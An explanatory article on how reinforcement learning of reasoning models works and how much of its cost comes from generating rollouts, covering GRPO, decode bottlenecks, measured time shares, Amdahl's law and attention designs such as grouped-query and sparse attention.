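# Does cheaper inference make reinforcement learning of reasoning models cheaper?

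## How is a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually build a reasoning model in three stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

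The model has to write the attempts it learns from, so a developer pays for a great deal of inference, which is running a model to produce text, during training. The effect of cheaper inference on the total cost depends on how the training loop works. In this loop, the policy is the model being trained, at a given version of its weights. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including the reasoning, any calls to outside tools and the final answer.

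### One step on one problem

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 models, includes a competition problem that reduces to finding the one positive integer n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The answer is 12. Suppose this problem comes up in training.

The generator (the chips and software that produce rollouts) receives the problem and has the policy answer it several times. DeepSeek used 16 rollouts per problem. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the usual number, and 64 for very hard tasks such as writing low-level GPU code. The policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the rollouts differ. One might factorise the equation and reach 12, while another might try a few small values of n and give up.

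A checker then compares each final answer with the reference answer and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The checker does not examine the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches 12 by a faulty argument gets the same reward as one that reaches it by a sound argument. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics problems because their correctness is hard to determine. It also added a second reward for setting out the working in the required format, which the example below ignores.

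The rewards now have to become instructions for changing the weights. Most open-weight models use some variant of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a later paper using the same method, writes out as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

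If two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. A rare success therefore changes the weights more than a common one, and a rare failure on an easy problem changes them more than a common failure.

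The trainer, the chips and software that compute gradients and update the weights, applies the advantage to every token of the rollout, false starts included. It raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. To keep one batch from moving the policy too far, GRPO maximises, for each token,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the weights now being updated, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, and ε is a limit that the developer sets. Once a token in a good rollout has become more likely by the fraction ε, making it likelier still earns nothing.

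Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO displaced, compares a rollout's reward with the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network and used the group's average reward instead. This saves memory and computation in the trainer, but the generator must supply several rollouts of every problem.

### The group that teaches nothing

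If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update even though the generator has written eight answers. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) call such a group degenerate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*.

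How often all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail depends on how well the problems' difficulty suits the policy. If the policy solves a problem half the time and its attempts are independent, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. At a solve rate of 90%, it happens in 43%. Using sixteen rollouts would lower that to about 19% but take twice as much compute to generate them. The waste can be large in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, an open Chinese model, on programming tasks that turned out to be too easy for it, an average of 55% of the problems were solved by every rollout in their group, and the average reward stayed flat.

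### Why old rollouts will not do

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning use text that exists before training starts, while in reinforcement learning with GRPO the policy generates the text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) shows that the gradient has the same form in all three stages. For each token, it is a coefficient multiplied by the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. The coefficient is always 1 in pre-training and fine-tuning, because the text is assumed to be worth imitating. In GRPO it depends on the advantage, which can be negative.

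A developer could in principle generate one large stock of rollouts at the start and train on it repeatedly. Fine-tuning on only the correct answers in such a stock is an established method, and DeepSeek used it for one stage of R1. In reinforcement learning, however, the stock becomes outdated as the policy changes. The advantages are computed from the old policy's results, and the new policy may solve a problem seven times in eight that the old one solved only twice in eight. The ratio ρ also drifts away from 1, until clipping removes many tokens from the update. The old rollouts also contain the old policy's mistakes rather than the ones the new policy needs to correct. Wang and colleagues make a related point about training on only correct answers, which is that drawing them from the current policy yields continued improvement late in training, when the model has moved far from its starting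 point.

The published algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* therefore draws new rollouts from the updated policy at every step. DeepSeek relaxed this a little for R1-Zero, the version of R1 that it trained by reinforcement learning alone. It generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update with each, so the last batch came from weights that were 15 updates old. Then it generated another 8,192. Over 10,400 updates this adds up to some 5.3 million rollouts, each of which the trainer used once. (Many newer systems let generation and training overlap, which makes rollouts somewhat staler still.)

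### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Generating a token and training on it use a chip in very different ways. Inference has two phases, prefill, in which the model processes the existing text in one parallel pass, and decode, in which it generates new text one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the whole network because it depends on the token before it. The problems in DeepSeek's mathematics set averaged 122 tokens, while a rollout could run to 32,768, so nearly all the inference in such a run is decode. Tasks with tool calls involve more prefill because the model also has to process each tool's output.

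To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens at each step, the model keeps a KV cache, which holds two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each attention layer (the layers that let a token draw on the tokens before it). With full attention, in which every token can look at every earlier one, the model rereads the whole cache for each new token. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that LLaMA 2-13B, an older model with an uncompressed cache, needs 6.7 GB of cache for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 GB for its weights. Sixteen rollouts of that length would need 107 GB of cache. Newer designs store far less per token, but answers have grown longer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the cache of LLaMA-3 8B, which has a more compact design, at 17.2 GB for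 a hypothetical 128,000 tokens, slightly more than its 16 GB of weights.

All these bytes have to move from the chip's memory to its arithmetic units, and this transfer usually limits decode speed. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives a simple bound. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 GB and reads 3.3 TB per second, so reading its full memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. A model that fills the memory can generate at most 42 tokens per second in a single sequence, however fast the arithmetic is. A rollout of 32,768 tokens would take at least 13 minutes.

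With batching, the chip can fetch the weights once and use them to advance many rollouts by one token each. According to the textbook's calculation, Google's TPU v5e needs about 240 sequences in progress together before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the weight multiplications. With a single sequence, the chip uses less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. But each rollout has its own KV cache, so doubling the batch doubles the cache traffic, and attention during decode stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

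*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) estimates that Gemma-4-31B, when writing answers of about 340 tokens with long documents in its context, spends 23 milliseconds per answer on weight arithmetic and 253 milliseconds on memory reads for attention. The estimate assumes a large batch, which reduces the weights' share of the time, and contexts of about 41,000 tokens, which increase attention's share. The split would be quite different for a short answer to a short question.

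The trainer's speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by fetching weights. It receives finished rollouts, so it can process all their tokens in parallel, as in prefill, and use each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens.

### FLOPs, GPU-hours and dollars

The computation needed for generation and training can be compared in FLOPs, the floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) that each requires. By a common rule of thumb, generating one token takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, or individual weight, and training on one takes about 6. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, 37 billion of 671 billion in DeepSeek-R1, though the chips must still hold all the parameters in memory.

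Generation seems to account for roughly a quarter of the loop's FLOPs if the trainer uses every token once. But it often takes more time than any other part of the loop, from about half of a training step to more than 90% in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collect. Its share of time can be much larger than its share of FLOPs because a chip spends much of its decoding time waiting for data from memory.

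Developers rent chips and price training runs by the GPU-hour, which is one chip occupied for one hour, busy or idle, and so includes that waiting. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $202,000, or a little under four cents per rollout, including its share of the updates. Training R1 itself took another 41,000 GPU-hours and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000, bringing the total to $294,000. This total excludes the pre-training of the underlying model and the trial runs on a smaller one.

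A saving measured in FLOPs, GPU-hours or dollars need not appear in the other two units. A better decoding method can cut GPU-hours while FLOPs stay the same or even rise. A fall in rental prices reduces the dollar cost without changing GPU-hours or FLOPs.

### How this stage became central

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think on each problem. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gap between the two models came from reinforcement learning.

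DeepSeek's paper, published four months later, gave much firmer evidence on that point because it followed one model through one run. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the same exam and reached 77.9% without supervised fine-tuning. Its answers lengthened steadily as it trained. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. As answers lengthen, each training step takes more compute, because the policy generates more tokens per attempt and, with full attention, each token takes more compute to generate as the text before it grows.

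Cheaper generation reduces only part of the cost of a training run, so the run may not become cheaper in proportion. Each step also includes scoring the rollouts, updating the weights and transferring the new weights to the generator. The total cost also depends on how many steps the policy needs to reach the ability that the developer wants. Gholipour and colleagues therefore measure efficiency by the cost of reaching a target quality, since a cheaper method saves nothing if it never reaches that quality.

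## How much of the cost of a training run is inference?

Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic in a training run but a much larger share of the time. Its share of the time limits how much a developer can save by making generation cheaper.

### From FLOPs to GPU time

For a model with N active parameters, the usual rule of thumb is that generating a token takes 2N FLOPs and training on it takes 6N, for a total of 8N. Generation needs one forward pass through the network. Training needs another forward pass and a backward pass, which computes how the objective depends on each weight and takes about 4N FLOPs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) and *sGPO* (2026) both use this accounting. Their totals rise to 10N for versions of GRPO that also run every rollout through a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy used to keep the new one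 from drifting too far.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic of attention itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this at about 2% of the total for Beam's pre-training, but it grows with the length of the text, so it matters more in long rollouts.

How long the arithmetic takes depends on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic that a workload achieves:

GPU time = FLOPs / (peak FLOPs per second × utilisation)

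Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters runs on Nvidia H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion FLOPs per second, and achieves 5% of that peak when generating tokens and 40% when training. Generating a million tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 22 minutes on one chip. Training on them takes three times as many FLOPs but only 8 minutes, so generation takes up 73% of the total GPU time.

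If both phases use the same kind of chip, the size of the model and the peak speed cancel out, and generation's share of GPU time is

1 / (1 + 3u_g/u_t)

where u_g is the generator's utilisation and u_t the trainer's. Only the ratio matters. Generation takes half of the time if the trainer uses its chips three times as well as the generator does, 73% if it uses them eight times as well, and 90% only at 27 times.

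The 40% utilisation for training is on the high side. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for training Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, but Beam's developers reached 21% in steady pre-training on newer B300 chips, and 18% once they counted the slow steps after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another recent model, gives an average of 21% for pre-training and well below 10% for post-training, which mixes generation with fine-tuning. If training utilisation is 20% and decode stays at 5%, generation's share drops to 57%. Developers can easily misread this ratio in their logs, because the utilisation reported by verl, a popular training framework, covers only policy updates and omits generation and the reference model (*Planner-R1*, 2025).

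Direct figures for decode are scarcer, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) allows an estimate. It breaks down the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens and occupied 27,400 H100-hours, while the generator occupied 68,500. By the 2N and 6N rule, utilisation was about 3.7% for the trainer and 0.5% for the generator, including idle time. The generator's figure was probably somewhat higher, since it also wrote rollouts that the trainer never used. Both figures are around a tenth of those in the example, but their ratio is 7.5, close to the 8 assumed there. Generation took 71% of the GPU-hours.

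### Discarded rollouts, extra passes and reuse

So far the trainer has used every rollout exactly once and made no other pass over it. Real systems often do otherwise.

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops the groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and generates more groups until the batch is full. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) says this requires generating rollouts for three times as many problems as each batch uses. Generation then takes 6N FLOPs for every token that reaches the trainer, so it accounts for half of the FLOPs and 89% of the GPU time in the example.

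Extra passes by the trainer have the opposite effect. The ratio ρ in GRPO's objective needs the probability that the old weights gave to each token. The generator has already computed this, but its software can give slightly different probabilities from the trainer's even with identical weights. Many systems therefore have the trainer recompute the log-probabilities in a forward pass, which takes another 2N FLOPs per token. A reference model adds 2N more. These passes are fast because they process all tokens in parallel, but not always as fast as their FLOPs imply. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 seconds per step for the recomputation and 31 for the update, a ratio well above the one-third expected from FLOPs alone.

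A developer can also make several updates with the same rollouts. Four passes over each batch quadruple the trainer's work and reduce generation to 40% of the GPU time. This makes the run cheaper only if the later passes improve the policy enough to reduce the number of rollouts it needs.

| Case | Generation's share of FLOPs | Generation's share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer uses each rollout once | 25% | 73% |
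| The same, with training at 20% utilisation | 25% | 57% |
| Trainer discards two thirds of the rollouts | 50% | 89% |
| Trainer recomputes log-probabilities | 20% | 67% |
| Trainer recomputes them and runs a reference model | 17% | 62% |
| Trainer uses each rollout four times | 8% | 40% |

All rows assume 5% utilisation in decode and, apart from the second, 40% in the trainer.

### What researchers have measured

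Most published timings come from papers that propose ways to speed up generation, so the researchers have a reason to pick workloads in which generation takes most of the time. Gholipour and colleagues, by contrast, took their measurements for a survey. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, for 60 steps, with prompts and answers as long as those in a week of traffic to a Microsoft Azure service. In a second run, they kept the prompts and lengthened the answers to imitate long reasoning.

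At the other extreme, *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) timed models of the same size that were learning mathematics and programming with very long answers. Two papers used a far smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four training algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) varied the batch size. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general figure for long answers without tying it to a particular model.

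| Measured by | Set-up | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, 16 Huawei Ascend 910B chips, everyday answer lengths | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | The same, with longer answers | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 Nvidia A40 chips | at least 50% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average of four algorithms | 65% |
| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 32 Nvidia GB200 chips, two runs | 66% and 72% |
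| Zhang and colleagues | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% |
| He and colleagues | 32B models, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) |
| He and colleagues | The same, up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |

Another figure given for inference's share of a training run, "over 90%", is repeated more often than it is measured. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives it as typical but takes it from an earlier paper on OpenRLHF, a training framework. Gholipour and colleagues cite *APRIL* among their sources for the same claim. Measurements by He and colleagues do show shares above 90%, at least with long answers.

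Answer length seems to explain much of the spread in inference's share. Gholipour and colleagues changed only the answer length between their two runs, and the share rose by nine percentage points. Model size explains much less, since 32-billion-parameter models appear at both ends of the table. Longer answers also take longer to train on, but they raise inference's share because decode slows down as the KV cache grows, and because many of the generator's chips sit idle at the end of a batch until the last few answers are finished.

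Generation's share of the time also depends on the algorithm. In timings by Chang and colleagues, PPO and GRPO took almost the same time per step to generate answers to the same set of mathematics problems, 31.5 and 31.8 seconds. The rest of the step took 16 seconds with PPO, which has to train a second network, and 11 seconds with GRPO. Generation therefore took 66% of the time with PPO and 74% with GRPO. With DAPO, on a different set of problems, it took 54%.

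Jiang and colleagues found that generation time grows in proportion to the number of rollouts only above a certain batch size. Below that size, batching makes extra rollouts add less time than the first ones.

Inference's share of the cost can change during a run. In one run that He and colleagues followed, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so timings from the start would have been a poor guide to the whole run.

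### Shares of time, GPU-hours and dollars

If the same chips take turns generating and training, a phase that lasts 70% of the time also uses 70% of the GPU-hours. Many systems instead run both phases at once on separate chips, so a phase's share of the time can differ widely from its share of the GPU-hours. In one test, Iso and colleagues used 12 machines for generation and 4 for training. The trainer waited for rollouts for only 10.4 of the 75 seconds in each step (14%), but generation occupied three quarters of the chips throughout.

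The Olmo 3 reasoning model shows how many answers a single run can give. Generation took 71% of the GPU-hours in reinforcement learning. It also took 87% of the energy in the model's own post-training, because a generator chip drew about 600 watts and a trainer chip, which was often idle, between 130 and 220. The trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for rollouts, so if one counts only the hours in which chips were working, generation's share was about 91%. (*Olmo 3* puts generation at roughly five times the compute of training on this basis. With 20 machines generating and 8 training for a quarter of the time, the ratio should be ten.)

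For a developer who rents all the chips at the same hourly price, generation makes up 71% of the bill, because idle hours cost as much as busy ones. If the generator's chips had cost half as much per hour as the trainer's, generation would have made up 56%.

### The speed-up of the whole run

Suppose that a run takes one unit of time, of which generation takes a fraction f, and that generation becomes s times faster. Generation now takes f/s, everything else still takes 1 − f, and the whole run is faster by a factor of

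1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing about speeding up one part of a process.

| Generation's share, f | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 10 | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.54 | 2.11 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 5.26 | 10 |

If generation takes 70% of a run's time, doubling its speed cuts the run's time by 35%, and instant generation would cut it by 70%. Further speed-ups help less: after a fourfold speed-up, generation takes 37% of the remaining time, so doubling its speed again makes the run only 1.23 times faster. These calculations use generation's share of time. Using its 25% share of FLOPs instead would wrongly imply that faster decoding could never make a run more than 1.33 times faster.

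The formula's predictions are close to the measured speed-ups. In their first run with Qwen3-8B, Iso and colleagues cut generation from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds per step, a speed-up of 1.54. The formula predicts that the whole step would be 1.34 times faster, and they measured 1.35. For their second run, it predicts 1.40 and they measured 1.41. The formula also matches Chang and colleagues' timings to within about 1% for PPO, GRPO and DAPO. In their fourth case, where the model could call tools, the speed-up was 1.28 instead of the predicted 1.37, because the time spent on everything except generation grew from 26 to 30 seconds.

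That last case breaks the formula's assumption that everything outside generation stays the same. The formula also assumes that s describes the entire generation phase, including prefill and any waiting for slow rollouts. Iso and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the policy checks them in one pass. In their first run, each pass yielded 2.77 tokens on average. Using 2.77 as s gives a speed-up of 1.85, far above the measured 1.35, because drafting and checking also take time.

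The formula also assumes that generation and training happen one after the other. If they overlap and the trainer mostly waits for the generator, as in Olmo 3's set-up, faster generation would shorten the rental of both, and the formula would understate the saving. If they overlap and the trainer is slower, faster generation would not shorten the run.

A speed-up per step gives the same speed-up for the whole run only if the policy needs as many steps as before and its answers stay the same length. If a faster method requires 20% more steps, a 1.54-fold speed-up per step becomes a 1.28-fold speed-up for the run.

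### Costs other than generation

*Trust the Critic More* (2026) offers a rough way to see how much of a step does not depend on decoding. The paper compares the GPU-hours of each step in one run, which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 32 chips, with the FLOPs spent on decoding in that step. The best-fitting line is

GPU-hours = 6.11 + 27.41 × (decoding FLOPs / 10¹⁸)

with a correlation of 0.87. The constant corresponds to about 11 minutes per step that would remain however little the policy wrote. Faster decoding would in fact leave more than that, because longer answers also take longer to score and to train on, and the line counts this extra time as if it belonged to decoding.

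Scoring time varies widely by task. Comparing a number with a reference answer takes almost no time, whereas a programming task may require a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the generated code runs against tests. Some tasks need a second language model as a judge. Judging is also inference, so better decoding may speed it up too, but if a developer times scoring separately, f won't include that saving. Rollouts that use tools also pause until the tool responds, and a faster chip doesn't shorten the pause.

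After each update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the generator. In the runs by Iso and colleagues, this transfer and other preparation took about 2 seconds out of 185, over fast links within one cluster. Gholipour and colleagues warn that in other systems weight transfer, like scoring, can delay the whole loop.

Building tasks of suitable difficulty adds to the cost. Olmo 3's developers had a model attempt candidate problems and removed those it solved too often. This filtering and generating synthetic data for earlier stages together took 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, whose AMD chips are less powerful than H100s. Some methods keep checking difficulty during training. One that Gholipour and colleagues list uses a teacher model for this, which takes about 13% of the training time.

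Experiments and failed runs can use far more compute than the final runs. Reinforcement learning for all the Olmo 3 models used 1.41 million GPU-hours, of which the final runs used 115,000. The other 92% went to experiments with reward design, generation strategies and training settings, including failed runs. Morrison and colleagues cite a similar independent estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs made up between 10% and 23% of spending on research computing at three major AI companies.

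Faster generation also makes experiments cheaper, because they consist largely of rollouts. Generation took 64% of the GPU-hours Olmo 3 used for reinforcement learning, including development. But it was only 11% of the 8.3 million GPU-hours used by the whole project, a total that includes pre-training but not synthetic data. If generation for reinforcement learning had taken no GPU time, the total would have fallen by about 11%, or somewhat more if the training GPUs had also spent no time waiting.

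## How does model architecture change the cost of generating long answers?

During decode, the rollouts in a batch share each reading of the weights, but every rollout has its own KV cache. How To Scale Your Model turns this into a lower bound on the time that it takes to add one token to every rollout, when memory bandwidth is the limit:

step time = (bytes of weights + rollouts × bytes of cache per rollout) / memory bandwidth

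While the caches are small, adding a rollout to the batch takes almost no extra time. In a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope said that serving a model without batching can cost a thousand times more. Batching helps less as rollouts lengthen, because each added rollout has its own large cache to read. The model's architecture determines the size of the weights and caches that must be read, and the amount of arithmetic per token.

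### Formulas for attention

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each new token, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key of every earlier token, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. The cache holds the keys and values, so its size is

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

where a KV head is one set of keys and values, and the head size is the number of entries in each vector. Comparing a query with a key takes 2 FLOPs per entry, and adding a value to the average takes another 2, which gives

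attention FLOPs per new token = 4 × layers × query heads × head size × earlier tokens

MiniMax-M2, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax, is a convenient example because it uses full attention in every layer. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), it has 62 layers, each with 8 KV heads of size 128. Each KV head stores a key and a value for every token, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the cache grows by 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes per token, or about 254 KB. A rollout of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 25 GB of cache.

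### How many rollouts fit on a machine

A machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. M2's 229.9 billion parameters take up 230 GB of that at one byte each, which leaves 410 GB for caches.

| Length of each rollout | Cache per rollout | Rollouts that fit | Tokens per second, whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5 GB | 161 | 6,600 |
| 32,000 | 8.1 GB | 50 | 2,100 |
| 60,000 | 15.2 GB | 26 | 1,100 |
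| 100,000 | 25.4 GB | 16 | 660 |

Once the memory is full, each step takes about 24 milliseconds because the chips have to read everything in it. Each step generates one token per rollout, so a machine that fits a tenth as many rollouts generates a tenth as many tokens per second. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, a single group of 16 rollouts fills the memory. The arithmetic takes less than a millisecond of each step in every row.

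The table's estimates are simplified and could be too low or too high. Real rollouts are at different stages, so more of them fit in memory than if all had reached full length. If each token's choice of experts is independent, each step with 16 rollouts would use only about 40% of M2's experts, and skipping the rest would raise the table's last figure to about 850 tokens per second. But Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, warns that padding and buffers usually push real memory use above such estimates.

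### When attention takes more arithmetic than everything else

M2 uses 9.8 billion active parameters per token, which take 19.6 billion FLOPs. Attention takes another 1.52 million FLOPs for each earlier token, so it reaches 19.6 billion after about 13,000 tokens and almost eight times that at 100,000. Over a whole rollout, the average token attends to only half the final length, so attention accounts for half of the total arithmetic in a rollout of about 26,000 tokens.

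The crossing point varies between models. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts it at eight times the model's width (the size of the vector that represents a token between layers) for a dense model of typical proportions, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. M2's width of 3,072 would give about 25,000 tokens, but its query heads together are twice as wide as the model, which halves the figure to about 12,000.

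### Fewer active parameters

A mixture of experts reduces only the arithmetic outside attention. If M2 used all its parameters for every token, that arithmetic would be 23 times larger, and attention wouldn't match it until about 300,000 tokens. Cutting the active parameters saves the largest share of the arithmetic on short answers, because attention makes up more of the total as answers grow.

The saving in memory traffic is also smaller than the saving in arithmetic. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, but different tokens use different ones. A batch of 161 rollouts would use nearly all of them, so the chips have to read nearly all the weights.

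### Smaller cache entries

In the original design of attention, every query head had its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set. M2's 48 query heads share 8 KV heads, so its KV cache is a sixth of the size it would be without sharing. Without it, the cache for a 100,000-token rollout would take 152 GB.

How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for LLaMA 2-13B, which has no such sharing, on eight TPU v5e chips. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the memory holds about 16 sequences and the chips can generate at most 788 tokens per second. With a cache a fifth of the size, the memory holds 64 sequences and the limit rises nearly fivefold, to 3,757 tokens per second. The smaller cache doesn't reduce the attention arithmetic, because each query head still compares its query with every earlier key.

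DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache further by storing one compressed vector per token in each layer, from which all the heads derive their keys and values. Figures from the developers of vLLM, a popular inference program, imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs 86 KB per token at 16 bits, a third of M2's figure, although DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much larger model. During decoding, however, every query head works directly on the compressed vector, which is several times longer than an ordinary key, so the model does more arithmetic for each earlier token.

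### Sliding windows and linear attention

Some designs use sliding-window attention, in which each token in a layer can use only the most recent few hundred or few thousand tokens. The layer can discard older keys and values, so its cache and its arithmetic per token stop growing once the text fills the window. Models usually combine these layers with some full-attention layers, which can still use the whole text.

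The saving grows with the length of the rollout. If half of M2's layers had an attention window of 4,096 tokens, the cache would shrink by 48% for a 100,000-token rollout but only 30% for a 10,000-token one. MiniMax tested such hybrids for M2 and rejected them, mainly because they did worse on long texts.

Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size state that the layer updates at each token, so the computation per token no longer depends on the token's position. State-space models, a related family, also carry a fixed-size state but derive their update rule from the mathematics of dynamical systems. The drawback of both is that the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token and has only what the state has retained, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains.

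Developers therefore tend to mix linear and ordinary attention layers. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an earlier 80-layer MiniMax model with one ordinary layer after every seven linear ones. Only its ten ordinary layers have a growing cache, so the total cache grows at an eighth of the usual rate.

A fixed state can also make it harder to share work between rollouts. When a group of rollouts starts from the same long text, such as a code repository, the generator can process that text once and reuse its cache. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that this is especially valuable for coding agents, but some implementations of linear and compressed attention don't support it. He regards this as a limit of current software, not of the designs.

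### DeepSeek-V3.2 and learned sparse selection

Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens but uses only some of them for each new token. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called the lightning indexer chooses which. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the indexer's score for an earlier token s, when the model is processing token t, as

I(t, s) = Σ_j w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

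Each indexer head j compares its own query q with a short key k stored for token s. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the weights w, which depend on token t, determine how much each head counts. The model then applies its main attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

With full attention, the arithmetic for a text of L tokens grows as L², because each token attends to all those before it. If each token attends to at most a fixed number k of selected tokens, the arithmetic grows in proportion to L. With k = 2,048, a rollout shorter than 2,048 tokens gains nothing. Over a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the main attention handles 2.7 times fewer pairs of tokens than full attention would, and over one of 60,000 tokens, 15 times fewer. The indexer that selects the tokens still has to score every earlier token, so its work grows as L², but it does far less work per token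 and can use 8-bit arithmetic.

Sparse selection also reduces how much data the chips read during decoding, but it makes the stored cache slightly larger. If the indexer's key has 128 values, as in DeepSeek's next model, it takes up 256 of the 1,408 bytes that V3.2 stores per token in each layer at 16 bits. For each new token, V3.2 reads all of these small keys but only 2,048 of the larger entries. This cuts the data read for a token at position 10,000 from 0.70 to 0.30 GB, and at position 60,000 from 4.2 to 1.1 GB. Each step is therefore faster, but the machine can't fit more rollouts, because the whole cache has to stay in memory in case any part of it is used for a later token.

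DeepSeek measured how the cost of a token varies with its position in V3.2 and its full-attention predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. It benchmarked both models as it runs them for users, on H800 chips priced at $2 per hour, and reports that V3.2 was significantly faster on long texts. For short prompts, DeepSeek runs V3.2's prefill in a different mode that only imitates the sparse selection, because this is more efficient.

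To convert the older model to sparse attention, DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the distribution of the full attention. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with sparse attention switched on. By the 6N rule, and at 40% utilisation, the second stage would take about 150,000 GPU-hours, about 1.5 times as many as R1-Zero's whole reinforcement-learning run. A developer can recover that compute only over many training runs, or by serving the model to users.

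### DeepSeek-V4 and compressed sequences

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, also reduces the number of cache entries. Latent compression makes each entry smaller but keeps one for every token. V4 merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, using two kinds of attention in alternating layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

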